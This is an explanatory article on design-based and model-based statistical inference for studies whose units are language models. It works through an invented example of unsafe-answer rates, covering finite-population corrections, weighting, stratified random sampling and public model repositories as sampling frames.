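# Design-based and model-based inference when the units are trained AI models

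## Two ways to justify a standard error across language models

Design-based and model-based inference are two ways of drawing statistical conclusions about a whole from a part. In design-based inference, every probability comes from a known random procedure, such as a lottery that decides which households a survey will visit. In model-based inference, the probabilities come from a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how the data arose, and the units need not have been chosen at random. Statisticians developed both approaches in the first half of the twentieth century to study people, farms and households. Many AI researchers now face the same choice because they test a handful of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text), average the results and report a standard error. A standard error estimates how much a figure would typically vary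 if the study were repeated, but its formula doesn't specify what counts as repeating the study.

In the invented twelve-model example, a researcher takes three language models from each of four developers, asks them for help with something dangerous, and records how often each one gives an unsafe answer. Each rate comes from 5,000 independent responses.

| Developer | Unsafe answers, three language models (%) | Developer's average (%) |
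|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 44, 48 | 44 |
| B | 20, 24, 28 | 24 |
| C | 10, 14, 18 | 14 |
| D | 30, 34, 38 | 34 |

The twelve rates average 29 per cent. To get a standard error, the researcher adds up the squared distances of the rates from 29, which come to 1,628. Dividing by 11 (one less than the number of rates) gives the sample variance, s² = 148.0, and its square root is s = 12.17. Dividing s by √12 gives a standard error of 3.51 percentage points. With the t distribution on 11 degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21.3 to 36.7 per cent.

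The arithmetic is correct, but the formula works on any twelve numbers. The standard error of 3.51 is meaningful only if something varies from one repetition of the study to the next and moves the mean by about that much.

If repeating the study means collecting new responses from the same twelve language models, a standard error of 3.51 is too large. A rate of 40 per cent, estimated from 5,000 independent responses, has a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 5,000), or about 0.7 points. Each of the twelve rates would shift by something like half a point, and their mean by much less, since some rates would rise while others fell. Almost all of the variance of 148.0 comes from differences between the language models, which would not change if the researcher used the same twelve again. So 3.51 is right only if a repetition would involve other language models, or other underlying rates for the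 same ones, and the researcher must explain where those would come from.

A *unit* is one of the things counted in the sample size. Here each unit is a trained language model, so n is 12, even though the study collected 60,000 responses. An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, such as the average unsafe rate over a stated set of language models. The 29 per cent is an estimate of it. A *finite population* is a definite list of existing units whose values are fixed whether or not anyone has measured them, such as every language model on sale through a particular website on a particular day. A *superpopulation* is a hypothetical process, or an infinite population, from which we assume the existing units came.

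The same data can serve estimands of either kind. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) discusses an experiment on racial discrimination in access to justice whose units are 96 lawyers. If the question is about those 96, they are the finite population. If they are assumed to be a random sample from a larger group, such as all lawyers in California, the estimand is the average over that group. (Strictly, California's lawyers are also a finite population, but the paper treats them as a superpopulation.) The paper notes, citing Ding and colleagues, that the same estimator is unbiased for both quantities but has a different sampling variance for each. A reader who sees "29 per cent, standard error 3.51" therefore cannot check the standard error until the researcher has said what the 29 per cent estimates.

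### Neyman: fixed rates, random selection

The history *Sample survey theory and methods* credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with the foundations of the design-based approach. The failure of a sample from the 1921 Italian census prompted his work. The original census sheets were going to be destroyed, so the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample of the records to keep. They deliberately picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample would match Italy as a whole on seven known characteristics. The sample matched the national averages for those seven, but often matched poorly on the averages of other characteristics.

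Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that the problem lay in purposive selection itself, and not only in an unlucky choice of districts. An estimate from a purposely chosen sample is trustworthy only if the quantity of interest is linearly related to the characteristics that guided the choice. Testing this assumption requires the extensive enquiry that sampling was supposed to make unnecessary. When Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. He wanted a method whose stated error rate would hold "whatever the unknown properties of the population", and he found it in random selection. On his advice, a Polish institute sorted 123,383 small districts into 113 groups and drew 1,621 districts at random. Neyman could then put a limit on the likely error before the census figures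 that might have revealed it were published.

In this approach the population mean is an average of fixed numbers, and chance enters only through the choice of units. Write yᵢ for the unsafe rate of language model i on a list of N language models, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the researcher selects that language model and 0 if she doesn't. The mean of her sample is

ȳ = (1/n) Σ Zᵢ yᵢ

with the sum running over the whole list. The yᵢ are constants and only the Zᵢ are random. To know how the Zᵢ behave she needs a *sampling frame*, which is the list from which she selects, and for each language model on it an *inclusion probability*, the chance that it enters the sample. If she draws twelve by a fair lottery without replacement, the variance of ȳ over repeated lotteries is S²/n times the finite population correction, 1 − n/N, where S² is the variance of the N fixed rates. On a long list that correction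 hardly matters, and 3.51 is then her estimate of how far the mean would typically move if the lottery came out differently.

In the twelve-model example, the researcher did not choose the language models by lottery. She may have picked them because they were well known, because she had accounts with those four developers, or because the set looked balanced to her, which is roughly what Gini and Galvani were after. The Zᵢ then have no distribution. Neyman wrote in a footnote that there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors" without random variation or random sampling. The other approach relies on random variation.

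### Fisher: rates as draws from a process

Twelve years earlier, Ronald Fisher had put the randomness elsewhere, in the drawing of the data from an imagined population. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he described the purpose of statistics as replacing a mass of data with a few quantities that keep the relevant information. The statistician does this by constructing a "hypothetical infinite population" and treating the actual data as a random sample from it. Fisher used a die as his example. Saying that a five has probability one-sixth means that fives make up one-sixth of an imagined infinity of throws with the die in its original condition. It does not mean that any six throws will include one five, or that six million will include exactly a million. The statement remains true even if the real die wears out after a year.

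Applied to the example, Fisher's approach needs a statistical model. The simplest is

Yᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is the mean rate that the process would give in the long run and the εᵢ are independent deviations with mean zero and a common variance σ². The index i now runs over the same twelve places in every repetition, and the rates themselves change. One imagines running again the whole business of research, data collection and engineering that produced these twelve language models, and getting twelve other rates. The variance of the mean is σ²/n, the sample variance of 148.0 estimates σ², and the standard error is 3.51 once more. But the estimand has become μ, a property of the process, which need not equal the average over any list of language models that exist.

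Sterba (2009), in *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations*, explains what justifies treating fixed measurements as random draws. The researcher writes down a statistical model of how the values arose and adds an assumption about their distribution, for example that the deviations are independent and all have the same normal distribution. This assumption makes the measured values realisations of a random variable, whether or not anyone sampled at random. It has to be reasonable given how the units came into the study. If they came in groups, or if some kinds of unit were more likely to be included, the statistical model must include that too.

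Researchers can easily take the first two steps and forget the last. In a review Sterba cites, 76% of observational studies from the 2006 volumes of four psychology journals used nonrandom samples. Of those, 58% reported some grouping or uneven selection but left at least part of it out of the statistical model. Economists who compare a few states or industries are in a similar position. Kline and Masten (2025) observe in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* that these economists traditionally assume their units come from a hypothetical infinite "super" population.

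Fisher was more demanding than this practice suggests. He held that there is no falsehood in treating any set of *independent* measurements as a random sample, since they are a sample of whatever the same "matrix of causal conditions" would produce. The postulate of randomness then becomes the question "Of what population is this a random sample?", which he thought every practical statistician must ask frequently. For the twelve language models, the population might be everything that these four developers could have released, or everything that the industry could have built with current methods. These populations have different means, and probably different variances, yet the calculation gives 3.51 for all of them. The twelve rates also do not look independent, because the three rates within each developer lie no more than 8 points apart, while the developers' averages range from 14 to 44.

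A major attraction of the model-based approach is that it can support conclusions about language models that had no chance of being sampled. According to Sterba, design-based inference only describes the units that had some chance of selection and supports no conclusion about what would happen under other circumstances. A random sample of this year's language models therefore cannot support a conclusion about next year's unless the researcher assumes a process that links the two. A serious objection is that deliberately engineered products may not come from any such process. Even Fisher (1925), in *Theory of statistical estimation*, conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification".

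The two names are convenient shorthand and shouldn't be taken too literally. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) point out that both men used randomisation, in different ways, and Fisher was a leading advocate of randomly assigning treatments in experiments.

### How the two approaches fit together

O'Neill (2024), in *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory*, writes both approaches in a single notation. The notation starts with an infinite sequence of random values, called the superpopulation. The first N values are the finite population, and the first n are the sample. Design-based results are conditional on the N values in the finite population, so only their order, which determines which values are in the sample, remains uncertain. Model-based results do not condition on those values.

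Let Ȳ be the mean of the finite population. The total error of the sample mean as an estimate of μ splits in two, in the way that *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits it for a more elaborate estimator:

ȳ − μ = (ȳ − Ȳ) + (Ȳ − μ)

The first bracket is the error from seeing only some of the existing units. The second is the error from the existing units being only one outcome of the process. Under O'Neill's assumptions, the first has variance σ²(1/n − 1/N), the second has variance σ²/N, and the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the familiar σ²/n. If we test every language model on the list, the first bracket disappears but the second remains. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) likewise notes that, for its own estimator, the finite-population setting has no randomness left when n equals N.

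O'Neill also shows that for Ȳ, the mean of the existing list, both approaches lead to the same confidence interval. The standard error therefore depends more on whether the estimand is Ȳ or μ than on which approach one takes. The agreement between the approaches depends on the strong assumption that the values are *exchangeable*, which means that their joint probability stays the same when one relabels the units. Any n of them are then equivalent to a simple random sample from the list. If the researcher drew a simple random sample, she has that equivalence by construction. Otherwise she has to argue that swapping the labels "developer A" and "developer C" would not have changed what she expected before she saw the data.

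### The word "model"

Fisher complained in 1922 that statisticians used the same name, such as "mean" or "standard deviation", for both the true value and its estimate, and he blamed this confusion for much bad theory. O'Neill makes a similar complaint about sampling textbooks, which use σ² for the variance of a finite list in one tradition and of a superpopulation in the other.

The word "model" is especially ambiguous in research on AI. In *model-based inference* it means a set of probability assumptions, while in most AI papers it means a trained system. Both meanings can appear within a few lines of each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses "every model is scored in every category", where the models are AI systems, and in the same discussion "model specifications" and "a mixed model", where they are regressions. An expert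 can tell these apart from context, but a phrase like "the variance of the model" is ambiguous even to an expert, and "the model is random" could mean that someone selected an AI system at random or that a regression contains a random term.

Consistently writing *language model* for the trained system and *statistical model* for the assumptions avoids this confusion. "Model-based" always refers to a statistical model, so a study of language models can be entirely design-based. "Design-based" is also ambiguous, since Kline and Masten note that some economists now apply it to particular strategies for identifying causes. Here it has the older meaning from survey sampling, in which the probabilities come from a known random procedure.

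### Randomness over prompts is something else

Many AI papers already report standard errors, but these usually concern the test questions and so don't address the problem of the twelve language models. In the best-known proposal, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) of the AI company Anthropic assumes that the questions in an evaluation were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite superpopulation of questions. Miller uses this assumption, which is Fisher's device, to get from the score on one particular set of questions to the underlying skill they are meant to measure.

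The standard error is again s/√n, but n is now the number of questions, and s² is the variance of one language model's scores across them. Miller divides that variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from noise in the answers, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Asking each question many times reduces only the noise. In his worked example, with right-or-wrong scoring and question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited repetition would remove two-thirds of the variance. The calculation must also allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

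The language model is still fixed, not random. When Miller compares two language models, he takes the difference in their scores on each question and works out how the average difference would vary if the same two models were given other questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* extends this approach to a larger group, with a random effect for each question and a fixed effect for each language model. This is a sensible way to find out which of several named models did better, but it gives no information about models outside the group.

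The twelve-model example contains both kinds of uncertainty. *Measurement error* is the uncertainty about one language model's rate that comes from testing it on a limited number of responses. Here it is between 0.4 and 0.7 points for each rate, and the researcher could reduce it by collecting 50,000 responses from each language model instead of 5,000. The 3.51 would barely change, because it reflects the distance between a language model at 10 per cent and another at 48, which extra prompts would not reduce.

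*Beyond statistical significance* (2025), which examines language-processing systems on tasks in several human languages, shows how much a standard error depends on what is allowed to vary. The analysis first resampled the scores within each language and kept the set of languages fixed. It then resampled the languages as well, because a user might care about a different set. The standard errors rose considerably, all to at least 0.5 points of F1 (a common accuracy score), and many differences between systems fell below two standard deviations. The systems and their scores were the same in both analyses, and only the imagined repetition changed. Going from the twelve language models to a wider class of language models changes the imagined repetition in the same way.

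### The questions in order

A researcher who wants to put a standard error on the 29 per cent needs to answer four questions in order, because each answer limits the ones that can follow. Researchers usually choose a formula first and then look for a population, which is the wrong order.

1. Which language models is the claim about? It may be these twelve, a longer list of existing ones, or a process that will go on producing more. This fixes the estimand.
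2. What was random? Somebody may have drawn the language models by lot, or assigned a treatment to them by lot, or retrained them from random starting points. It may also be that only the prompts and responses varied.
3. How are the language models related? If three from one developer behave alike, twelve units carry less information than twelve independent ones, and the division by √12 is too generous.
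4. What should the paper report? If the earlier answers support a standard error, they also determine which one. If they don't, the researcher still has twelve rates, each measured to within about a point and a half, and has to decide how to present them without the 3.51.

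## Deciding which models the claim is about, and when the standard error is zero

In the twelve-model example, the 29 per cent could be a claim about at least four targets, and the researcher's tests leave more unknown about each target than about the one before.

| Target | A claim about it | What she doesn't know after testing |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve language models she tested | "These twelve average 29 per cent." | Each one's exact rate, since she has only 5,000 responses from it |
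| Every language model on a stated list at a stated date | "The language models on sale through this website on 1 October average 29 per cent." | Also the rates of those she didn't test |
| What a training recipe, or the industry, could have produced | "Current methods lead to 29 per cent on average." | Also how other outcomes of the same process would have differed from the existing ones |
| Language models not yet built | "Next year's releases will average 29 per cent." | Also how the process will change |

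The list needs a date because developers keep releasing and withdrawing language models. The third row covers two targets, a single training recipe and the whole industry. A *training recipe* is the data, architecture, code and settings of a training run, without the random seed, which is the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the data. Only the seed varies between imagined outcomes when the claim is about one recipe, but the recipes vary too when it is about the industry, and the variance could then be much larger.

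### When the twelve are the whole population

Suppose a company has to choose one of these twelve language models for a chat service because its contracts rule out all others. The company has no interest in what else the four developers might have built. The twelve models are its whole population, and the researcher has tested all of them.

Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, calculate that the finite population correction reduces a standard error by 29.3 per cent when the sample is half of the population, and by 50 per cent when it is three-quarters. If the researcher had drawn her twelve models by lot from a list of 24, her standard error of 3.51 would fall to 2.48. With a list of 16, it would fall to 1.76. With a list of twelve, it would be zero, and she wouldn't need a lottery because the sample would include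 every model on the list.

Measurement error is then the only error left. A rate p estimated from 5,000 independent responses has variance p(1 − p)/5,000. If the responses are also independent across language models, the variances add up, and the standard error of the mean of the twelve is

(1/12) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 5,000)

The first language model contributes 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 to the sum, and the total for all twelve is 2.308. Dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0215, and dividing that by 12 gives a standard error of 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 28.6 to 29.4 per cent, whereas the standard error of 3.51 points gave an interval from 21.3 to 36.7 per cent.

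The 0.18 figure assumes that the errors are independent across models. If the researcher sent the same few hundred prompts to all twelve language models and wants to draw conclusions about prompts in general, an unusually provocative batch would raise all twelve rates together. The errors would then not cancel as the formula assumes, so 0.18 would be too small.

A buyer will probably care more about the differences between products than their average. Developer C's two safest language models have rates of 10 and 14 per cent. The 4-point difference has a standard error of √((0.09 + 0.1204)/5,000), or 0.65 points, so the buyer can be confident that the first is safer on this test. If she mistakenly treated 3.51 as the error on each rate, she would conclude that she couldn't tell the models apart with this test.

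Pollet (2013), in *Much ado about p*, warns against confusing measurement error with sampling error. He discusses studies that correlate average IQ with other characteristics across all 50 US states and report a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real relationship). Doubt about how well an IQ figure represents a state does not make the 50 states a sample, though researchers may think it is a reason to report a p-value. Pollet is right to separate the two errors, but he goes too far when he says that no statistical inference is possible once the data cover the whole population. The true average of the twelve language models is fixed, yet the researcher knows it only to within about a third of a point.

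Some researchers leave out sampling error when they have data on the whole population. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* examines every significance test that eight psychology journals reported in a standard format over those years. Since these results were the entire population of interest, the study gives only descriptive statistics. Research on whether athletes' birth dates affect their selection for teams often does the opposite. Gibbs, Shafer and Dufur found in *Why Infer?* that 10 of 13 such studies had applied inferential statistics to complete populations.

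The standard error is zero only for descriptive estimands, such as an average or a difference between existing products. A researcher estimating the effect of a treatment would still lack each language model's outcome under the condition it didn't receive. The economist Joshua Angrist, in *Pop Quiz*, gives this as one reason we need inference even in a finite population.

### What a wider claim requires

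Most safety researchers want to draw conclusions about more than twelve products, and social scientists have long argued about what can be concluded from a complete set of units. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) use the term *apparent population* for a data set that contains every unit that could be collected, even in principle. The full set of language models that the four developers released last year fits this description, since nobody can add to last year's releases. The models trained from a recipe don't fit it, because a developer who still has the recipe can run it again and produce another. So the twelve rates can be an apparent population for a question about last year's releases and a small set of observations for a question about recipes.

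Hirschauer and colleagues argue that a complete population leaves "neither need nor room for statistical inference". To get a standard error above zero, the researcher has to assume a superpopulation. Hirschauer and colleagues accept that this assumption can make sense for a fairly stable system whose regularities last longer than the period of data collection. But the researcher has to say how long she thinks those regularities last, because otherwise readers can't judge whether the assumption is plausible.

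For language models, a claim about "current methods" is too vague. A claim about "the methods these four developers used between January and December" is better, because releases later in that period could show it to be wrong. A long period would be hard to defend because training methods change from one release to the next, and a short one supports few conclusions about the future. Stating the period also doesn't show that releases vary at random within it. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) treats such assumptions as commitments about the world.

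Quillien (2015), in *Population finiteness is not a concern for null hypothesis significance testing*, replied to Pollet that researchers who use all 50 states are rarely interested in the states themselves. One of the studies that Pollet criticised tested a theory that the human body trades brain development against immune defence. The study was about the human brain and used the states only as a convenient source of data. Pollet had contrasted states with dice, which we can keep throwing. Quillien answered that if someone destroyed a die after an experiment, we could still use the recorded throws to test whether it had been fair.

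A safety researcher could likewise say that she is interested in what modern training methods produce, and that the twelve language models are the products that happen to be available. That is a legitimate target, and Quillien shows that a complete list needn't be the population of interest. But to use 3.51, the researcher must also assume that the models behave like throws of a die, which are independent repetitions of one physical process. Quillien doesn't show this, and three language models from developer A may share data, code and staff.

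Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, takes a position between these two. He argues that anyone who puts a confidence interval around a complete population implicitly makes a claim about some wider group, and that the interval is valid only as far as the findings generalise to that group. In his example of a presidential election with full turnout, a sampling error for candidate A's share would serve no purpose, because the votes cast decide the result. His other example, a cancer registry, may also contain every case in a country, but its users may care about future patients or other countries.

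The company choosing among twelve products is like the election example. A researcher who wants to warn the public about language models in general is in the same position as the registry, and has to say which other models she means. People often skip this step. Alexander reviewed 13 self-described whole-population medical studies that reported p-values or confidence intervals in their abstracts, and found that only two mentioned a wider group.

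Naming the wider group also lets readers ask whether the twelve models are typical of it. If she means all language models that the public can download, and her four developers only sell access through their own websites, the 29 per cent could be badly wrong and the 3.51 would not reflect that error. But Alexander's test doesn't produce a number, and a set of models can be typical on average without giving any basis for estimating how far the average might vary.

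Using Bayesian inference doesn't remove the need for a target wider than the observed population. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, agree that inference based on a repeatable data mechanism is inappropriate when the data are all the available observations. They propose a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities can express uncertainty about a quantity without reference to repeated samples. Alexander replies that if we have complete data on a population, any remaining probability must be about something beyond that population.

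He makes a similar objection to the bootstrap, which creates artificial samples by drawing from the data with replacement. For the twelve rates, it gives a standard error of about 3.4. This is close to 3.51 because the bootstrap also treats the twelve as independent draws, so the agreement doesn't support either figure.

### Variation between units and variation over time

Even with a clear target, the researcher may be using the wrong variance. Hirschauer and colleagues give the example of 100 students who happen to be in a classroom. If we assume that a random process generated their answers, we can draw conclusions about that process for these 100 students, but not about other students. For the language models, this would mean imagining that the same four developers produced the same twelve products again. Developer A might still be near 44 per cent and developer C near 14. Those lasting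 differences would not change the average from one repetition to the next, but they make up most of the variance of 148.0 used to calculate the standard error of 3.51.

The statistician Andrew Gelman bases his answer on this distinction. In *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population* (2009), he tells someone who has a complete set of legal cases that, if the aim is to predict future cases, the relevant uncertainty comes from variation between years. In *How does inference for next year's data differ from inference for unobserved* (2014), he adds that variation among units within a year differs from variation within a unit from year to year. He argues that including both in a statistical model turns a somewhat philosophical question about complete populations into a technical one about variances.

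His example is Gelman and King, in *Estimating the Electoral Consequences of Legislative Redistricting* (1990), which analyses elections to the lower houses of Ohio, Connecticut and Wisconsin. The results cover every district, so there is no sampling error. For district i in election t, their statistical model is

uᵢₜ = γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

where uᵢₜ is the Democratic share of the vote on a logit scale (a transformation that keeps predicted shares between 0 and 1). The γᵢ is the district's lasting political leaning, δₜ is a shift common to the whole state in that election, and εᵢₜ is a random deviation with variance σ².

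They estimated σ² from pairs of elections between 1972 and 1980, because differences between districts within one election also include the lasting leanings. For each pair, they measured how much the districts' results had changed after removing the statewide shift, then plotted the variance of these changes against the number of years between the elections. Some of the variance grows with time because districts gradually change. The part that would remain at a gap of zero years is 2σ², since each election contributes one random deviation. Their estimates of σ were 0.22, 0.19 and 0.22 in the three states, or about five percentage points in an evenly divided district. They could then use σ to estimate the uncertainty around the results of a single election.

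An AI researcher could use the same equation with developers in place of districts. A trained language model is a poor match for a district because it stays the same unless someone alters it, while a developer keeps releasing new models. A forecast for next year would combine each developer's lasting tendency, a shift common to the industry and a random deviation. But the twelve rates all come from one period, so they can't show how much a developer changes over time. The researcher would need rates for several generations of releases from each developer, measured on the same test.

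A forecast of next year's unsafe rate also has to predict the common shift, δₜ. Gelman and King didn't have to predict it because they wanted to know how many seats a party would win at each possible level of the statewide vote, so they let δₜ take every value. If a new training method lowered every developer's rate by 10 points, the average would fall by 10 points whether the study covered four developers or forty. Gelman and King also avoided comparing district results from before and after the boundaries were redrawn in 1971. Similarly, a major change in training methods may make a developer's earlier releases a poor guide to its later ones.

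Gelman is right that a statistical model can include both kinds of variation, but the researcher needs data on both. With only the twelve rates, she has no standard error for a claim about next year, and 3.51 does not approximate one.

### Weights are part of the estimand

The claim must also specify how much each language model counts. The 29 per cent gives every language model a weight of one-twelfth, so a product that hardly anyone uses counts as much as the most popular one. Suppose developers A to D have 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of all use, and each developer's use is evenly divided among its three products. The average over use is

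0.60 × 44 + 0.20 × 24 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.10 × 34 = 36.0 per cent

Both figures are correct. The 29 per cent describes the average product, which might interest someone studying how developers behave. The 36.0 per cent describes the average use, which matters more for estimating how often the public receives unsafe answers. The 7-point gap between them is about twice the supposed standard error of 3.51, and more testing would not close it.

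Survey statisticians also use weights to correct for unequal chances of selection. As Hirschauer and colleagues explain, a unit's sampling weight is one divided by its inclusion probability. If a survey selects 10 per cent of the units in one group and 20 per cent in another, each selected unit represents ten units in the first group and five in the second. These weights recover the average over the original list. When the researcher tests every language model on the list, each inclusion probability is 1, so every sampling weight is also 1 and makes no difference. The usage weights still matter because they are determined by the research question.

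If the twelve models are the whole population and the usage shares are known, the 36.0 has no sampling error, like the 29. Its measurement error is 0.26 points, slightly more than 0.18, because the average now depends heavily on developer A's three models. Uncertainty about which models people use probably matters more. The average would be 32 per cent if all of each developer's users chose its safest model, and 40 per cent if they all chose its least safe. General usage shares may also be wrong for this purpose, since people who want help with something dangerous may seek out the models most likely to give it. A researcher who reports 36.0 should therefore state which shares she used, what kind of use they measure and their date.

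## Drawing a real random sample of existing models

A researcher who wants to describe all the language models on a list, but can test only some of them, can test a random sample. She can then base her standard error on how she drew the sample, without assuming anything about how developers build their models. Most of the work is compiling the list, since drawing the sample takes only a few lines of code.

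1. Write the eligibility rule. It states what counts as a language model for this study, who must be able to use it, and on what date. Two people who apply the rule separately should end up with the same list.
2. Build the sampling frame by listing everything that meets the rule, and save a dated copy.
3. Remove duplicates. A language model that appears on the frame under two names has two chances of selection.
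4. Set the inclusion probabilities. They can differ between language models, but each must be above zero and the researcher must know it.
5. Draw by a recorded random procedure. She can publish the frame and the selection code first, then take the random seed from something outside her control, such as a national lottery result on a named future date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether she repeated the draw until she liked the outcome.
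6. Keep every selected language model in the sample, including any she turns out to be unable to test. Swapping in a more convenient one breaks the link between the sample and the lottery.
7. Estimate the average with the formula that matches the draw.

### One frame and two lotteries

Suppose that each of the four developers in the twelve-model example has eight eligible language models, so the frame has 32. The standard estimator for a random sample is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, write in a form equivalent to

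μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Zᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the length of the frame, πᵢ is the inclusion probability of language model i, and Zᵢ is again 1 if the lottery selects it and 0 if not. Zᵢ averages πᵢ over repeated lotteries, so weighting each rate by 1/πᵢ makes the estimator unbiased for the frame's true average.

In a simple random sample, every set of twelve models has the same chance of being drawn, so each πᵢ is 12/32, or 0.375. The twelve rates add up to 348. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is therefore 348/0.375 = 928, and dividing by 32 gives a mean of 29. This equals the ordinary sample mean, 348/12, because the inclusion probabilities are equal.

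The weights matter when the selection probabilities differ. If developer A had 20 of the 32 language models and the others had four each, drawing three per developer would select each of A's models with probability 0.15 and each of the rest with probability 0.75. The estimate would be (132/0.15 + 216/0.75)/32, or 36.5 per cent. The plain mean of 29 per cent would be too low because it underweights developer A, which has the highest rates and most of the frame.

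With eight each, the estimated variance of the mean under simple random sampling is

(1 − n/N) × s²/n = (1 − 12/32) × 148.0/12 = 7.71

and the standard error is its square root, 2.78. The finite population correction has reduced the earlier figure: 3.51 × √(1 − 12/32) = 2.78. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 22.9 to 35.1 per cent.

Alternatively, the researcher could hold four separate lotteries and draw three of the eight language models from each developer. Each developer is then a *stratum*, a group that every possible sample represents by design. The variance adds up one term per stratum:

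Σ (N_h/N)² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × s_h²/n_h

where N_h, n_h and s_h² are the number of language models on the frame, the number drawn and the sample variance for developer h. Developer A's rates of 40, 44 and 48 have a variance of (16 + 0 + 16)/2 = 16, and so do the other three sets. Each term is (8/32)² × (1 − 3/8) × 16/3 = 0.208. The four terms add up to 0.833, and the square root is 0.91. With 8 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from about 26.9 to 31.1.

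Both 2.78 and 0.91 refer to the average of the same 32 language models on the date of the frame. They differ because the lotteries differ. A simple lottery might pick six language models from developer A and one from developer C, which would push the mean up. Four separate lotteries can't do that, so the 30-point gap between A and C doesn't contribute to the 0.91. Neither figure covers a fifth developer or next month's releases. (If the researcher had also drawn the four developers by lot from a longer list, they would be clusters and the standard error would be much larger.)

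Simple random sampling would select exactly three language models from each developer in only about 4 per cent of draws. A reader of a study with such a balanced sample should therefore ask how the researcher drew it before accepting either standard error.

The 0.91 is less reliable than it looks because each s_h² comes from only three rates, and one very unsafe product among a developer's five untested ones could make the true variance much larger. Measurement error is a smaller problem. The finite population correction shrinks it along with the sampling error, although it would remain even if she tested all 32. Restoring the full measurement error raises 0.91 to 0.92.

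Three per developer is also the best way to divide the twelve tests. Skalnes and Oberst describe the usual rule, which goes back to Neyman, of sampling each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. All four developers have eight language models and a standard deviation of 4, so the rule gives them equal shares. If the researcher had expected one developer's rates to vary twice as much as the others', she should have drawn about twice as many models from it as from each of the others.

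Some random draws give needlessly imprecise estimates. She could include each language model independently with a probability of 0.375 (Poisson sampling). She would get twelve on average, but nine or fifteen would be quite common. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate would rise and fall with the sample size, and its standard error would be about 7.1 instead of 2.78. Dividing by the number actually drawn would remove most of this excess error. Skalnes and Oberst recommend fixing the size instead, in effect by repeating the draw until it gives exactly the intended number. They prove that in large populations the variance is never higher than under Poisson sampling and can be much lower. With equal probabilities, their method is the same as simple random sampling.

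They also describe a way to use easily obtained information about every model in the frame. Suppose the researcher runs a quick automated test on all 32 language models and the full test on a random sample of twelve. She averages the 32 quick scores, then adds the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the mean difference between the two tests (full score minus quick score). If she fixes the quick test in advance, the result is unbiased even when the quick test is poor, and only the variation in the differences affects the standard error. If the differences had a standard deviation of 4 points, a simple random sample would give a standard error of 4/√12 × √0.625, or 0.91 points, without any strata.

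### Public repositories as frames

Real frames are less tidy than a list of 32 language models from four developers. The largest public list of AI models is on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models for others to download. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved 2,556,240 records from it on 3 February 2026. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February. If the two counts are comparable, the list grew by about 4,500 entries a day, so a frame soon becomes impossible to reconstruct if its date isn't recorded.

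Copying the list is fairly easy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models by requesting them from the site in batches of up to 1,000. Deciding which models are eligible is harder. The most downloaded model in their data, for example, detects explicit images and would not belong in a study of language models. Public records don't always contain enough information to decide. For the 2025 study *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four annotators had to fill gaps in the records and documentation by determining by hand what each model takes in and produces, whether it derives from another, and whether access to it is restricted.

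Eligibility rules can greatly change the population being sampled. Wu and colleagues studied what makes a model popular. They removed repositories less than 180 days old, which left 1,935,844, and then those smaller than 300 mebibytes, which left 967,002. Requiring at least two "likes" from users left 66,909. These rules suited their question, but a safety researcher who used the same sampling frame would exclude every recent release and every obscure model. Even a perfectly random sample of the 66,909 would support no conclusion about the other 97 per cent of the original list.

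Most of the entries with a documented ancestry are derivatives. Wei and colleagues traced which models developers had built from which others, and their final network contains 685,139:

| Type | Number | How developers make it |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 | Without a recorded parent |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 | By training an existing model further on new data |
| Adapters | 270,177 | By adding small trainable parts to a model that stays fixed |
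| Quantised models | 124,908 | By storing the parent's numbers less precisely to save memory |
| Merged models | 14,455 | By combining the numbers of several models |

Only 9 per cent of the models in this network are base models. A simple random sample of twelve would contain one base model on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The largest connected group contains 43.7 per cent of the network, so about five of the twelve would typically come from it.

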